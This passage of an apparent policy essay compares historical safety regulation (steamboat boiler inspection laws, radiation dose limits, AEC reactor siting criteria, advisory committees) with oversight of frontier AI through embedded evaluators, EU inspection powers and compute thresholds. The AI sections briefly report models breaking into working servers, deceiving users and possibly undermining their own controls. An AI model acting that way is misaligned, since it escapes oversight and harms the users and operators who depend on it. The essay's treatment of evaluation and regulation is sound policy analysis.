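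Judges also had trouble finding suitable inspectors. The act barred anyone with an interest in making engines or boilers, which excluded most people who understood boilers, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that draws lessons from steamboats for AI. Each inspector decided for himself what "sound" meant, so standards varied from port to port.

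The U.S. Congress replaced this system for most passenger steamers on 30 August 1852, 33 days after at least 70 people died in the loss of the steamboat *Henry Clay* on the Hudson. The new law gave 25 customs districts two inspectors each, one for hulls and one for boilers, on salaries of $200 to $2,000 a year. Owners still paid for inspection, but they now paid the customs collector. An inspector who took any other fee lost his post and could go to prison.

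The president appointed nine supervising inspectors to visit the local boards and hear appeals. If a board neglected its duty, its supervisor reported it to the Treasury Secretary, who could dismiss the board's inspectors. A board that refused a certificate had to put its reasons in writing.

The third law, *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* (1871), kept this structure and tightened it.

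| | 1838 | 1852 | 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose inspectors | District judge, at the owner's request | Customs collector, district judge and supervising inspector, with Treasury approval | The same, but the supervising inspector had to agree |
| Who paid | Owner paid the inspector $5 per inspection | Government paid a salary; owner paid customs $20–35 a year | Government paid a salary; owner paid customs $25 a year, plus 5 cents for each ton above 100 |
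| Boiler check | Inspector's opinion, every six months | Yearly pressure test; valves, gauges and water supply | The same, plus plate strength and a sealed instrument to record excess pressure |
| Supervision | None | Nine supervising inspectors | Ten supervising inspectors under an inspector-general |
| Boats covered | Steamboats generally | Passenger steamers, except ferries, tugs and small canal boats | Nearly all steam vessels, including ferries, tugs and freight boats |

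The gaps in the 1852 law were partly political. In an August 1853 letter, published in Scientific American as *The New Steamboat Law*, an engineer who had lobbied for the law said its sponsors had wanted to include ferries but feared that "Mr. Vanderbilt and others" would then defeat the bill. He also complained that the new administration was already replacing supervising inspectors for party reasons. He had heard that the new supervisors in two districts did not know how to stop a steam engine.

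### The pressure test

An inspector who looked over a boiler could see rust and obvious cracks, but not whether a plate was brittle or had worn thin on the far side, or whether a riveted joint was about to fail. Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without a pressure test.

For the hydrostatic test, the inspectors filled the boiler with water and pumped in more until the gauge showed the required pressure. This strained every plate and joint at once, so a weak one leaked, bulged or split. Water stores little energy because it hardly compresses, so a boiler could fail the test without exploding as it would have under steam.

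High-pressure boilers, the usual kind on western rivers, had to withstand one and a half times their working pressure. The limit of 110 pounds per square inch applied to a new boiler 42 inches across with plates a quarter of an inch thick. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this one. The stress in the wall of a thin cylinder is roughly

stress = pressure × diameter ÷ (2 × thickness)

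For the standard boiler this gives a stress of 9,240 pounds per square inch in service and 13,860 in the test. A 48-inch boiler with the same plates reaches the same service stress at about 96 pounds of pressure, so that would be its limit, with a test at 144. An owner could ask for a lower test pressure but then had to run the boiler at a lower pressure too.

The 1852 act also dealt with low water, which the cold test did not cover. It required pumps that could keep the water at least four inches above the flues even when the boat was standing still. An engineer who let the level fall below three inches faced a $100 fine, and prison if the boiler exploded. Inspectors licensed engineers for a year at a time and could revoke a licence for negligence.

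### Explosions before and after the laws

Langlois and colleagues tried to measure what the laws achieved on the western rivers by dividing the number of explosions by the total miles that passengers and crew travelled. A count of explosions alone would be misleading because travel grew so much. Their figures imply four explosions in 1825 and six in 1860, but passengers and crew travelled about 55 times as many miles in 1860.

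In 1825 there were 0.080 explosions per million person-miles. The rate peaked at 0.101 in 1830, then fell to 0.009 in 1840. By 1851, before Congress required a pressure test, it was 0.0056, 93% below its 1825 level. It rose to 0.0079 in 1852, fell to 0.0022 in 1853, and stayed at or below 0.0043 for the rest of the decade.

To separate the effect of the 1852 law from this long decline, the researchers fitted an equation to the 36 annual figures:

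ln(explosion rate) = a + b₁ × year + b₂ × ln(fleet age) + b₃ × ln(crowding) + b₄ × law

"ln" is the natural logarithm. The average age of the fleet is a proxy for the age of the boilers, and crowding measures how many people the boats carried. The "law" variable is 0 through 1852 and 1 from 1853, when the new inspections began.

The estimate for b₄ was −1.049. Since the equation predicts the logarithm of the explosion rate, the rate after the law was e^−1.049, or 0.35, times what the other variables would predict, which is about 65% lower. The reported t-statistic implies a wide 95% confidence range for this reduction, from roughly 34% to 81%. The same calculation for deaths gives a fall of 83%. Separately from the law, the explosion rate was falling by about 16% a year, with fleet age and crowding held constant.

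The researchers found no detectable effect of the 1838 law. Such noisy data could hide a small benefit, but inspections without a test are unlikely to have achieved much.

They also checked whether the improvement began after 1852. When they moved the starting date to 1848 or 1850, the effect was not statistically significant. With 1854 or 1856 it was significant, though less strongly. They also used a Chow test to check whether the relationship between the variables had changed, and reported a result of 5.31, against a threshold of 2.71. Their working contains arithmetic slips, and their figures give about 3.9, which is still above the threshold.

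Finally, they used the pattern up to 1851 to project what would have happened without the change.

| Year | Actual explosions per million person-miles | Projected | Actual below projected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.00218 | 0.00950 | 77% |
| 1854 | 0.00476 | 0.00812 | 41% |
| 1855 | 0.00289 | 0.00750 | 61% |
| 1856 | 0.00127 | 0.00636 | 80% |
| 1857 | 0.00142 | 0.00573 | 75% |
| 1858 | 0.00180 | 0.00558 | 68% |
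| 1859 | 0.00256 | 0.00490 | 48% |
| 1860 | 0.00216 | 0.00373 | 42% |

The actual rates for 1854 and 1856 are slightly higher here than in the researchers' main series. That series and the researchers' traffic estimates give 47 actual explosions over the eight years, compared with about 131 projected.

This is fairly good evidence that something improved sharply around the time of the law. Langlois and colleagues think the law, especially the hydrostatic test, was the likely cause. But they represent the law with a variable that switches from 0 to 1 in 1853, so they cannot rule out other changes whose benefits appeared in the same years. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, wrought iron was replacing more brittle cast iron at the ends of boilers, and many owners had just fitted the separate "doctor" pump.

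The method also cannot show which part of the law worked, because the test, the licences and the water supply rules all took effect within a few months of one another. The projection assumes the earlier decline would have continued in the same way. A comparison with boats the 1852 law exempted, such as ferries and tugs, would have been more convincing, but the study does not make one.

### The *Sultana* and the law of 1871

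On 27 April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and burned on the Mississippi near Memphis. It was carrying more than 2,400 people, mostly Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. *Boiler Wrecks* puts the deaths at over 1,700, making this the deadliest maritime disaster in American history. It attributes the disaster to a badly repaired boiler, extreme overcrowding, and lax and corrupt enforcement that let the boat keep running.

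Under the 1852 law, inspectors were supposed to examine boats between the yearly tests, and engineers had to report serious damage or lose their licences. An inspector who relied on the yearly test alone would miss a bad repair made a month later. For some long voyages the certificate also limited the number of passengers, but the penalty for exceeding the limit was weak. Someone had to sue, and could recover only the fare plus $10 for each extra passenger.

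Congress concentrated on enforcement when it rewrote the law in 1871. A new supervising inspector-general had to make the local boards apply the rules uniformly. An inspector whose fraud or misconduct caused a death could go to prison for up to ten years for manslaughter. Inspectors could not have a financial interest in a steamboat or in any equipment the law required, or belong to an association of owners. Certificates for all passenger steamers except ferries now had to state a maximum number of passengers, though the penalty for overloading stayed the same.

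The 1871 act also made the rules easier to change. The supervising inspectors met every year, and any regulation they adopted had the force of law once the Treasury Secretary approved it. Congress also added a formula to the old fixed figure. In boilers made from newly inspected plates, steam could strain the plates to no more than one sixth of their measured strength. A manufacturer with better steel could use a higher pressure without waiting for another act. Langlois and colleagues' figures stop in 1860, so they cannot show whether the 1871 reforms made boats safer.

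### Assessors inside AI companies

The closest equivalents at AI companies are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing the finished model shortly before release is too late. It points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors and controls a model, much as the safety of a boiler depended on its crew.

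Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it was giving a METR team this kind of access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions.

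METR had previously worked mainly from documents. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic report, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Evaluators inside the company can watch a model during training and talk to the people building it, so they rely less on the company's own account.

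OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations, each with an agreed scope: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

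The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay. The company had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that is only embarrassing. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers judge how far to trust a favourable report.

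OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

That is also the main weakness of both schemes. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company.

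Funding is a separate difficulty. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. If little of that comes from AI companies, METR is much better placed than the steamboat inspectors of 1838, who lived on owners' fees. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, also helps businesses deploy AI. A conflict-of-interest rule like the one in the 1871 act would probably disqualify it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report.

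*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests remedies that resemble the reforms of 1852 and 1871. It proposes standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as the Treasury Secretary could dismiss a negligent inspector. The paper defines four levels of assurance and places the best practice as of January 2026 at the lowest.

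Even with better contracts, assessors would have no pass mark. The boiler inspectors of 1852 tested against a required pressure and could withhold a certificate. An assessor at OpenAI or Anthropic can report that a model sometimes deceives its users, but there is no agreed standard for how much deception is too much. Bills in Congress would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they would face the same problem.

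### What the European Commission can inspect

In the European Union, the Commission inspects general-purpose AI models, and a model's provider cannot simply dismiss it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents from the provider and, if those are not enough, to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and its source code, and it can require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

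A provider that breaks the rules or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

It is less clear when these powers begin to apply to a model. By mid-October, after the summer's breaches, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think such testing falls outside the act, which exempts research and testing before release.

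The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a model that breaks into working servers is being tested in those conditions, whatever its developer intended. A company could reply that the act uses the phrase for a planned trial outside the laboratory, and that these models reached the servers by mistake. The company's case is weaker if the model was already on sale.

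If the lawyers are right, the Commission will often have to wait for a model's release before it can inspect anything. The 1852 law, by contrast, required inspectors to test a boiler before anyone used it. The delay matters more for AI because a developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, and Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise in that time.

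## Setting numerical limits on thin evidence

Boiler inspectors in 1852 could refuse a certificate because Congress had given them a pressure to test against. Radiation regulators also needed numerical limits, but they had to choose them before anyone could show at what level of exposure harm began.

### The first radiation limits

People who worked with X-rays reported burns and hair loss soon after Wilhelm Röntgen discovered the rays in 1895. Professional societies advised them on shielding but set no numerical limit on exposure. In the 1920s scientists discussed whether some dose was too small to cause visible injury, but they had too little data to specify one.

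In 1934 an American and an international committee of experts each recommended a "tolerance dose" for radiation workers. The American limit for the whole body was 0.1 roentgen a day and the international limit was 0.2. (The roentgen measures X-rays and gamma rays by the ionisation they cause.) *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) explains that the committees had calculated similar figures from the available data but rounded them differently. Both committees acknowledged that their evidence was incomplete.

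The wartime Manhattan Project adopted the American limit, although its staff handled many new and unstudied radioactive substances. Before the war, experiments on fruit flies had persuaded most scientists that even small doses could damage genes. Largely for this reason, the American committee halved its whole-body limit after the war, to 0.3 roentgen for a six-day week. It also replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose", to avoid implying that lower doses were harmless. These limits rested on weak evidence, but anyone with an instrument could check whether they were being met, and the committees could change them at a meeting.

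### Why reactors needed a siting rule

Nuclear reactors raised a harder question, because the public would receive a large dose only in an accident of a kind that had not yet happened. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, at first relied on distance. Its safety advisers had a rule of thumb by 1948 for the area around a reactor that the operator had to control:

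radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

Regulators assumed that in an accident half of the fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, would escape into the open air. A person at the edge of the reactor's exclusion zone would then receive 300 roentgens, which could be fatal. The zone needed a radius of one mile for a 10-megawatt reactor and about 17 miles for a power station generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

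Electricity companies wanted to build nuclear reactors much closer to their customers to save on transmission lines. Engineers made this possible by enclosing the reactors in strong, nearly airtight containment buildings. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) then had to judge how much closer to people a reactor could be if it had a containment building, and it did so one application at a time.

In 1958 the company planning a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, calculated that an accident could give a person at the site boundary a thyroid dose of 4,800 rem. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose that allows for biological effect.) The AEC's staff and advisers thought this much too high to accept as a standard, but they approved the site on conditions that included a tight containment building and more land. The commissioners asked for a comparison with three sites they had already approved.

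Clifford Beck, who ran the AEC's hazards evaluation branch, wanted to publish the criteria. In a notice of 23 May 1959, the AEC proposed to keep people at least a quarter of a mile from any reactor and half to three-quarters of a mile from a large one. Large reactors would also have to be 10 to 20 miles from large cities. Companies complained that the proposal was both too vague and too rigid. Titus LeClair of Commonwealth Edison asked whether the company's Dresden reactor was "large", since it would soon look small beside newer plants. James Fairman of Consolidated Edison did not want figures that might quickly go out of date. The AEC withdrew the proposal.

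The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) soon had to try again to set siting requirements. Its staff turned down a site for a small reactor at Jamestown, New York, and city officials complained that the agency was applying requirements that had not existed when the talks began. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took an interest, and in April 1960 the AEC's chairman, John McCone, told the committee that new siting requirements would be ready soon.

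### The worst credible accident

In principle, a regulator could work out how likely each accident was and how many people it would hurt, then decide whether the risk was acceptable. The AEC had tried this in 1957, in a study called WASH-740. WASH-740 asked experts how likely a reactor was to release large amounts of radioactivity outside its containment. Some thought no meaningful number existed. The others gave answers from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, a ten-thousandfold range. The study warned that the estimates had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Analysts did not attempt a full calculation until the 1970s.

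Beck's staff and the AEC's advisers therefore asked how bad an accident they could reasonably believe in, because they could answer that question. They called the worst such accident the maximum credible accident, later known as the design-basis accident. A reactor's design must withstand it without serious harm to the public.

This was a compromise between planning for the worst accident imaginable, which would have required regulators to put reactors hundreds of miles from any town, and assuming that enough safety equipment would always work, which would have let them approve any site.

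The accident chosen for water-cooled reactors was the complete break of a large coolant pipe. The cooling water flashes into steam, the fuel melts, and some of the fission products escape into the containment building. The calculation assumes that the building stays intact but leaks slightly. The result depends heavily on the building staying intact, because a failed containment would increase the consequences by several orders of magnitude.

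The method still depended on the unknown probability, because calling an accident "not credible" means judging its probability low enough to ignore. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961), Lee Hydeman, of an atomic energy project at the University of Michigan Law School, doubted that anyone could identify a maximum believable accident precisely, and added that smaller, more likely accidents might matter more, at least for test reactors. In the same document, Oak Ridge National Laboratory asked for separate and much stricter dose limits for minor accidents, such as a leak from a waste store.

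### From reactor power to a distance

Beck's criteria set two dose limits: 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. An applicant had to use them to work out three distances:

- The exclusion area had to be large enough that a person at its edge would stay within both limits for the first two hours after the release.
- Around it lay a low population zone, large enough that a person at its outer edge would stay within the same limits while the whole radioactive cloud passed.
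- The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far away as the outer edge of that zone.

The 25-rem figure came from existing advice about the emergency dose a radiation worker might receive once in a lifetime. No comparable advice existed for the thyroid, and Mazuzan and Walker call the 300-rem figure "completely arbitrary". J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge argued for 150 rem.

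DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962), in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, set out the method in full. Engineers usually call this paper TID-14844. Its assumptions can be applied to Dresden, which produced 630 megawatts of heat:

1. After a long period of operation, a reactor contains about 25,100 curies of iodine-131 for each megawatt of heat. (The curie measures radioactivity.) Dresden would therefore contain about 15.8 million curies.
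2. Half of the iodine escapes into the containment building, along with all the noble gases and 1% of the solids. Half of the escaped iodine sticks to surfaces, which leaves about 4 million curies of iodine-131 in the air.
3. The building leaks 0.1% of its contents a day, so about 330 curies of iodine-131 get out in two hours.
4. The weather is poor for dispersal. A wind of one metre per second blows steadily towards the person at the boundary, and the air is so stable that the cloud spreads slowly.
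5. That person breathes at the rate of someone active, 10 cubic metres in eight hours. Each curie of iodine-131 inhaled would give the thyroid about 1.5 million rem.

Four other forms of radioactive iodine add to the dose. When all five are included, the paper's values reduce to a simple formula:

thyroid dose in rem ≈ 11,000 × P ÷ d^1.5

Here P is the reactor's heat output in megawatts and d is the distance in metres. Setting the dose at 300 rem gives

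d = (11,000 × 630 ÷ 300)^(2/3) ≈ 810 metres

or about half a mile. Direct radiation from the building would fall to 25 rem closer in, so the thyroid limit decides the distance. DiNunno and colleagues also calculated half a mile for Dresden, which was the plant's actual exclusion distance. Its low population zone would extend 7.4 miles, so the nearest large town had to be at least 9.9 miles away. It was 14 miles away.

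This agreement does not show that half a mile was safe. DiNunno and colleagues presented the method as giving distances close to current practice, so it mostly put the AEC's earlier judgments into numbers. Even so, 4 of the 15 reactors they compared had smaller exclusion areas than the method required, and 2 were closer to a large town than it allowed. One of the four was Indian Point, near New York City, where the exclusion distance was 0.30 miles instead of the required 0.48. The AEC accepted the shorter distance because the reactor had a double containment.

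The method had a large safety margin as long as the containment held. DiNunno and colleagues estimated how much each pessimistic assumption might exaggerate the dose.

| Assumption | Possible exaggeration of the dose |
|---|---|
| No sprays or filters remove iodine from the building's air | 10 to 1,000 times |
| The leak does not slow as pressure falls | 5 to 10 times |
| The wind never changes direction | 2 to 50 times, if the leak lasts for days |
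| The air is unusually stable | 5 to 1,000 times, compared with the weather about 75% of the time |
| The building does not block direct radiation | 2 to 1,000 times, for direct radiation only |

They also listed ways the estimate could be too low. The total release into the building could in theory be six times larger, and at some sites the weather would occasionally be worse. If the containment failed at the start, the margin would disappear. The required distance to large towns was partly a precaution against such an accident.

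### The advisory committee's objections

The AEC had to consult the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a statutory panel of experts, on every reactor application. The committee opposed putting Beck's numbers in a regulation. *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), its letter to McCone dated 22 October, argued that no experiment could show the numbers to be correct. For example, researchers were still studying how much of a reactor's radioactive material would become airborne. The committee said official figures would therefore give "a false sense of positiveness".

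The committee also feared that the numbers would hold back progress. Applicants' ideas had shaped the way it judged sites, and it thought applicants might stop offering ideas if they only had to meet an official figure. It also thought they might stop looking for unexpected problems at a site once the AEC had approved it. The committee suggested that Beck's staff publish their method in technical papers, which would carry less authority.

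However, the committee was already using numbers of its own. The letter explains that it compared each application with a standard accident, which it called "an arbitrary artifact". This accident had the same release fractions as Beck's. The committee's dose limits were also similar: about 25 roentgens to the whole body and 200 to 300 rads to the thyroid. (For this kind of radiation, rads and rem are practically equal.)

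One of the commissioners asked for a clearer statement, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards replied on 13 December 1960 with *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors*. It begins with general principles, including that everyone outside the site should have "a reasonable chance of escaping serious injury" in a credible accident. The committee gave doses of 25 and 300 rem only as examples and said that their validity was open to question.

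Beck accepted that the figures were partly arbitrary, but that month he told the commissioners they were better than the undefined procedure then in use. He expected official numbers to encourage research, because companies would try to "beat the system" by proving that their reactors deserved more favourable numbers. A published calculation would also show how large the safety margins were and which uncertainties most needed study.

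Beck had the stronger case. The committee was right that nobody could prove the numbers, but its proposal would have left similar numbers in use without official standing. An applicant can challenge an arbitrary figure more easily when the regulator has published it and explained where it came from.

### What the AEC published

Beck and the committee compromised by issuing the criteria as a guide instead of a binding rule. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) *AEC Issues Reactor Site Criteria Guides for Public Comment* (1961) included the dose limits and an appendix with a sample calculation and a table of distances. The AEC received 34 formal comments. Most commenters welcomed the dose figures, but many objected to the appendix because they feared that its distances would become fixed and that the AEC would give too little credit for safety equipment. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum warned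 that figures, once set, would be very difficult to revise. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power wanted more numbers and fewer qualifying words.

The commissioners approved the final version on 23 March 1962 and announced it on 9 April. It became Part 100 of the AEC's regulations. The Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962) contains the text, which answers the objections in several ways:

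- The AEC called the criteria an "interim guide" and invited applicants to argue that other factors mattered.
- A footnote explained that 25 and 300 rem were reference values for comparing sites, and that the AEC did not consider them acceptable emergency doses for the public.
- Novel reactors needed more isolation or stronger safety equipment, to allow for the lack of experience.
- The sample calculation moved to TID-14844, which the AEC could update without amending the regulation.

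The last change was useful because the calculation was still developing. A reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of heat needed an exclusion distance of 0.53 miles in the 1961 appendix and 0.67 miles in TID-14844. Most of the increase came from a higher assumed breathing rate. The earlier figures imply an average over the whole day, while the later ones use the rate for an active person.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted this version. Its *Reactor Site Criteria* (1961) described publishing the dose values as "a policy decision" that made the criteria meaningful. This was fair, because research could show what 300 rem does to a thyroid but not whether the public should accept the risk of receiving it.

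The guide did well on three of the four tests of a workable rule. An applicant knew what to calculate, an outsider could repeat the calculation, and the AEC could change it. The guide was weakest at addressing the real cause of harm, because it used one large pipe break to represent every way a reactor might fail.

### Training compute as a threshold for AI

Legislators who wanted to regulate the most dangerous AI models had no unit like the rem. They used a proxy threshold, a measurable quantity that decides who is regulated because the danger itself cannot be measured. The quantity they chose was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, a common estimate is

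training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which puts its training at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations.

Compute was attractive for practical reasons. Models trained with more compute had generally been more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs.

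The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider then has extra duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order. In 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10^25, so the European threshold was close to the frontier of the time and the American one was somewhat beyond it.

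SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* explains why this test would have weakened over time. In 2024 the two conditions covered roughly the same models, but computing was getting cheaper. The Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of training with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At that price, a developer could use about 3 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but it had no power to lower the cost figure.

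More efficient training methods cause a different problem by reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. An early version of SB 1047 dealt with this by including any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold. Legislators removed that clause after industry pressure. In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as those the bill covered.

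Newsom was right that the threshold was weak, at least for general-purpose models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. These included models that had advanced the frontier, and many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, which California also counts.

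These models are therefore below the threshold in California and New York, however capable they are. Anthropic's largest models could be above it, since "most" does not mean all. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of the models below the American one. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be at five times the European threshold and half the American one.

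### A safety limit and a first filter

The AEC chose a radiation dose and calculated how far people had to be from a reactor to stay within it, using pessimistic assumptions about the weather and the leak. If those assumptions were wrong, the distance was probably greater than necessary. The required distance also grew with the reactor's power, so the guide could apply to larger plants.

The compute thresholds have no such margin. Nobody has worked out how much harm a model trained with 10^26 operations could do and then set the limit several times lower. A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that had needed 10^26 operations with about 1.1 × 10^25, and a threshold of 10^26 would not cover the new model.

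A lower threshold would give more protection but would also cover more developers of harmless models. Another option is to measure something closer to ability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss alone could miss dangerous abilities acquired later.

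The best defence of compute thresholds is that they only have to work as a first filter. While the AEC's figures helped decide whether a reactor could go ahead at a particular site, a compute threshold decides which developers must test their models and report on them, and the judgment about safety comes later. A rough measure available before training may therefore be more useful than a better one available only afterwards. Nathan Calvin, an adviser on SB 1047, also argued that small, specialised models are practically beyond the reach of any regulation, so a threshold loses little by excluding them.

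McCandlish's disclosure weakens this defence, because the models that the American thresholds miss include general-purpose ones from a leading company. A first filter can miss some dangerous models and still be useful, but only if the regulator has another way to reach them. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. It can also amend the threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by January 2027.

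## Expert advisory committees

An expert advisory committee lets an agency borrow knowledge it lacks. It usually has part-time members with jobs elsewhere. The agency sends them an application or a question, they study the evidence and write an opinion, and the agency decides. How much the advice matters depends on what the members can see, who reads their opinion and what the agency must do if it disagrees. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), for example, could overrule the advisers who opposed its numerical site criteria in 1960, but a 1957 law had made their reports on individual reactors public.

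### The first reactor committees

In June 1947 the AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller, to review the hazards of its own reactors. Teller later said the committee was about as popular as a traffic cop. Friends who wanted faster progress called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention, according to Mazuzan and Walker.

Teller thought trial and error was too dangerous when one accident could threaten a city. The committee therefore asked each reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show how they would prevent it. Members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found a plausible accident that the designers had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. An engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should be based on experience, and he resigned after the first meeting.

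By 1951 the AEC required a written hazards report for each planned reactor. The report described the reactor and its site, listed the known hazards with the supporting experiments and calculations, and estimated how much radioactive material a failure would release. AEC staff commented on the report and passed it to the committee. In routine cases the members could give an opinion without meeting, but for a new type of reactor they questioned the staff and the contractor in person.

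The AEC wanted only technical advice from Teller's group and kept for itself the job of weighing safety against the rest of its programme. In 1950 it created a second committee to consider matters such as nearby population and property values. It merged the two in July 1953 to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

The workload grew after Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Teller's committee had met twenty times in six years, while its successor met seven times between the spring of 1954 and April 1955. That month the AEC created its own staff to analyse reactor hazards. The commissioners could now get opinions on the same reactor from both the committee and the staff, and in 1956 those opinions differed.

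### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a 100-megawatt reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, had organised the company and planned to name the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The reactor was to be a fast breeder, which turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and so makes at least as much fuel as it uses. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

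The closest experience came from a much smaller experimental breeder reactor in Idaho, where part of the core melted during a test in November 1955. A reactor is easier to control if the nuclear reaction slows as the core heats up, but in the Idaho reactor, heat sped up the reaction under some conditions.

The advisory committee met on 3 June 1956 and sent the AEC its opinion three days later. It knew of no facts showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. But it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the company could run it there without danger to the public. It made three main requests:

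- experiments to show that the reaction would slow as the core heated up;
- research on whether melted fuel could collect, restart the reaction and break open the containment building;
- faster work on a larger experimental breeder, which the AEC did not expect to operate until 1959, about when the company hoped to start its own reactor.

All the members agreed on this letter, but some were much more worried than others. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, explained the differences to the AEC's staff. He was about 95% confident, apparently meaning that the proposed research would settle the safety questions, while some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50%. Some members wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view and let the commissioners decide what probability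 of an accident to accept.

The public learned of the letter by accident. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the committee's conclusions aloud to support a request for more research money.

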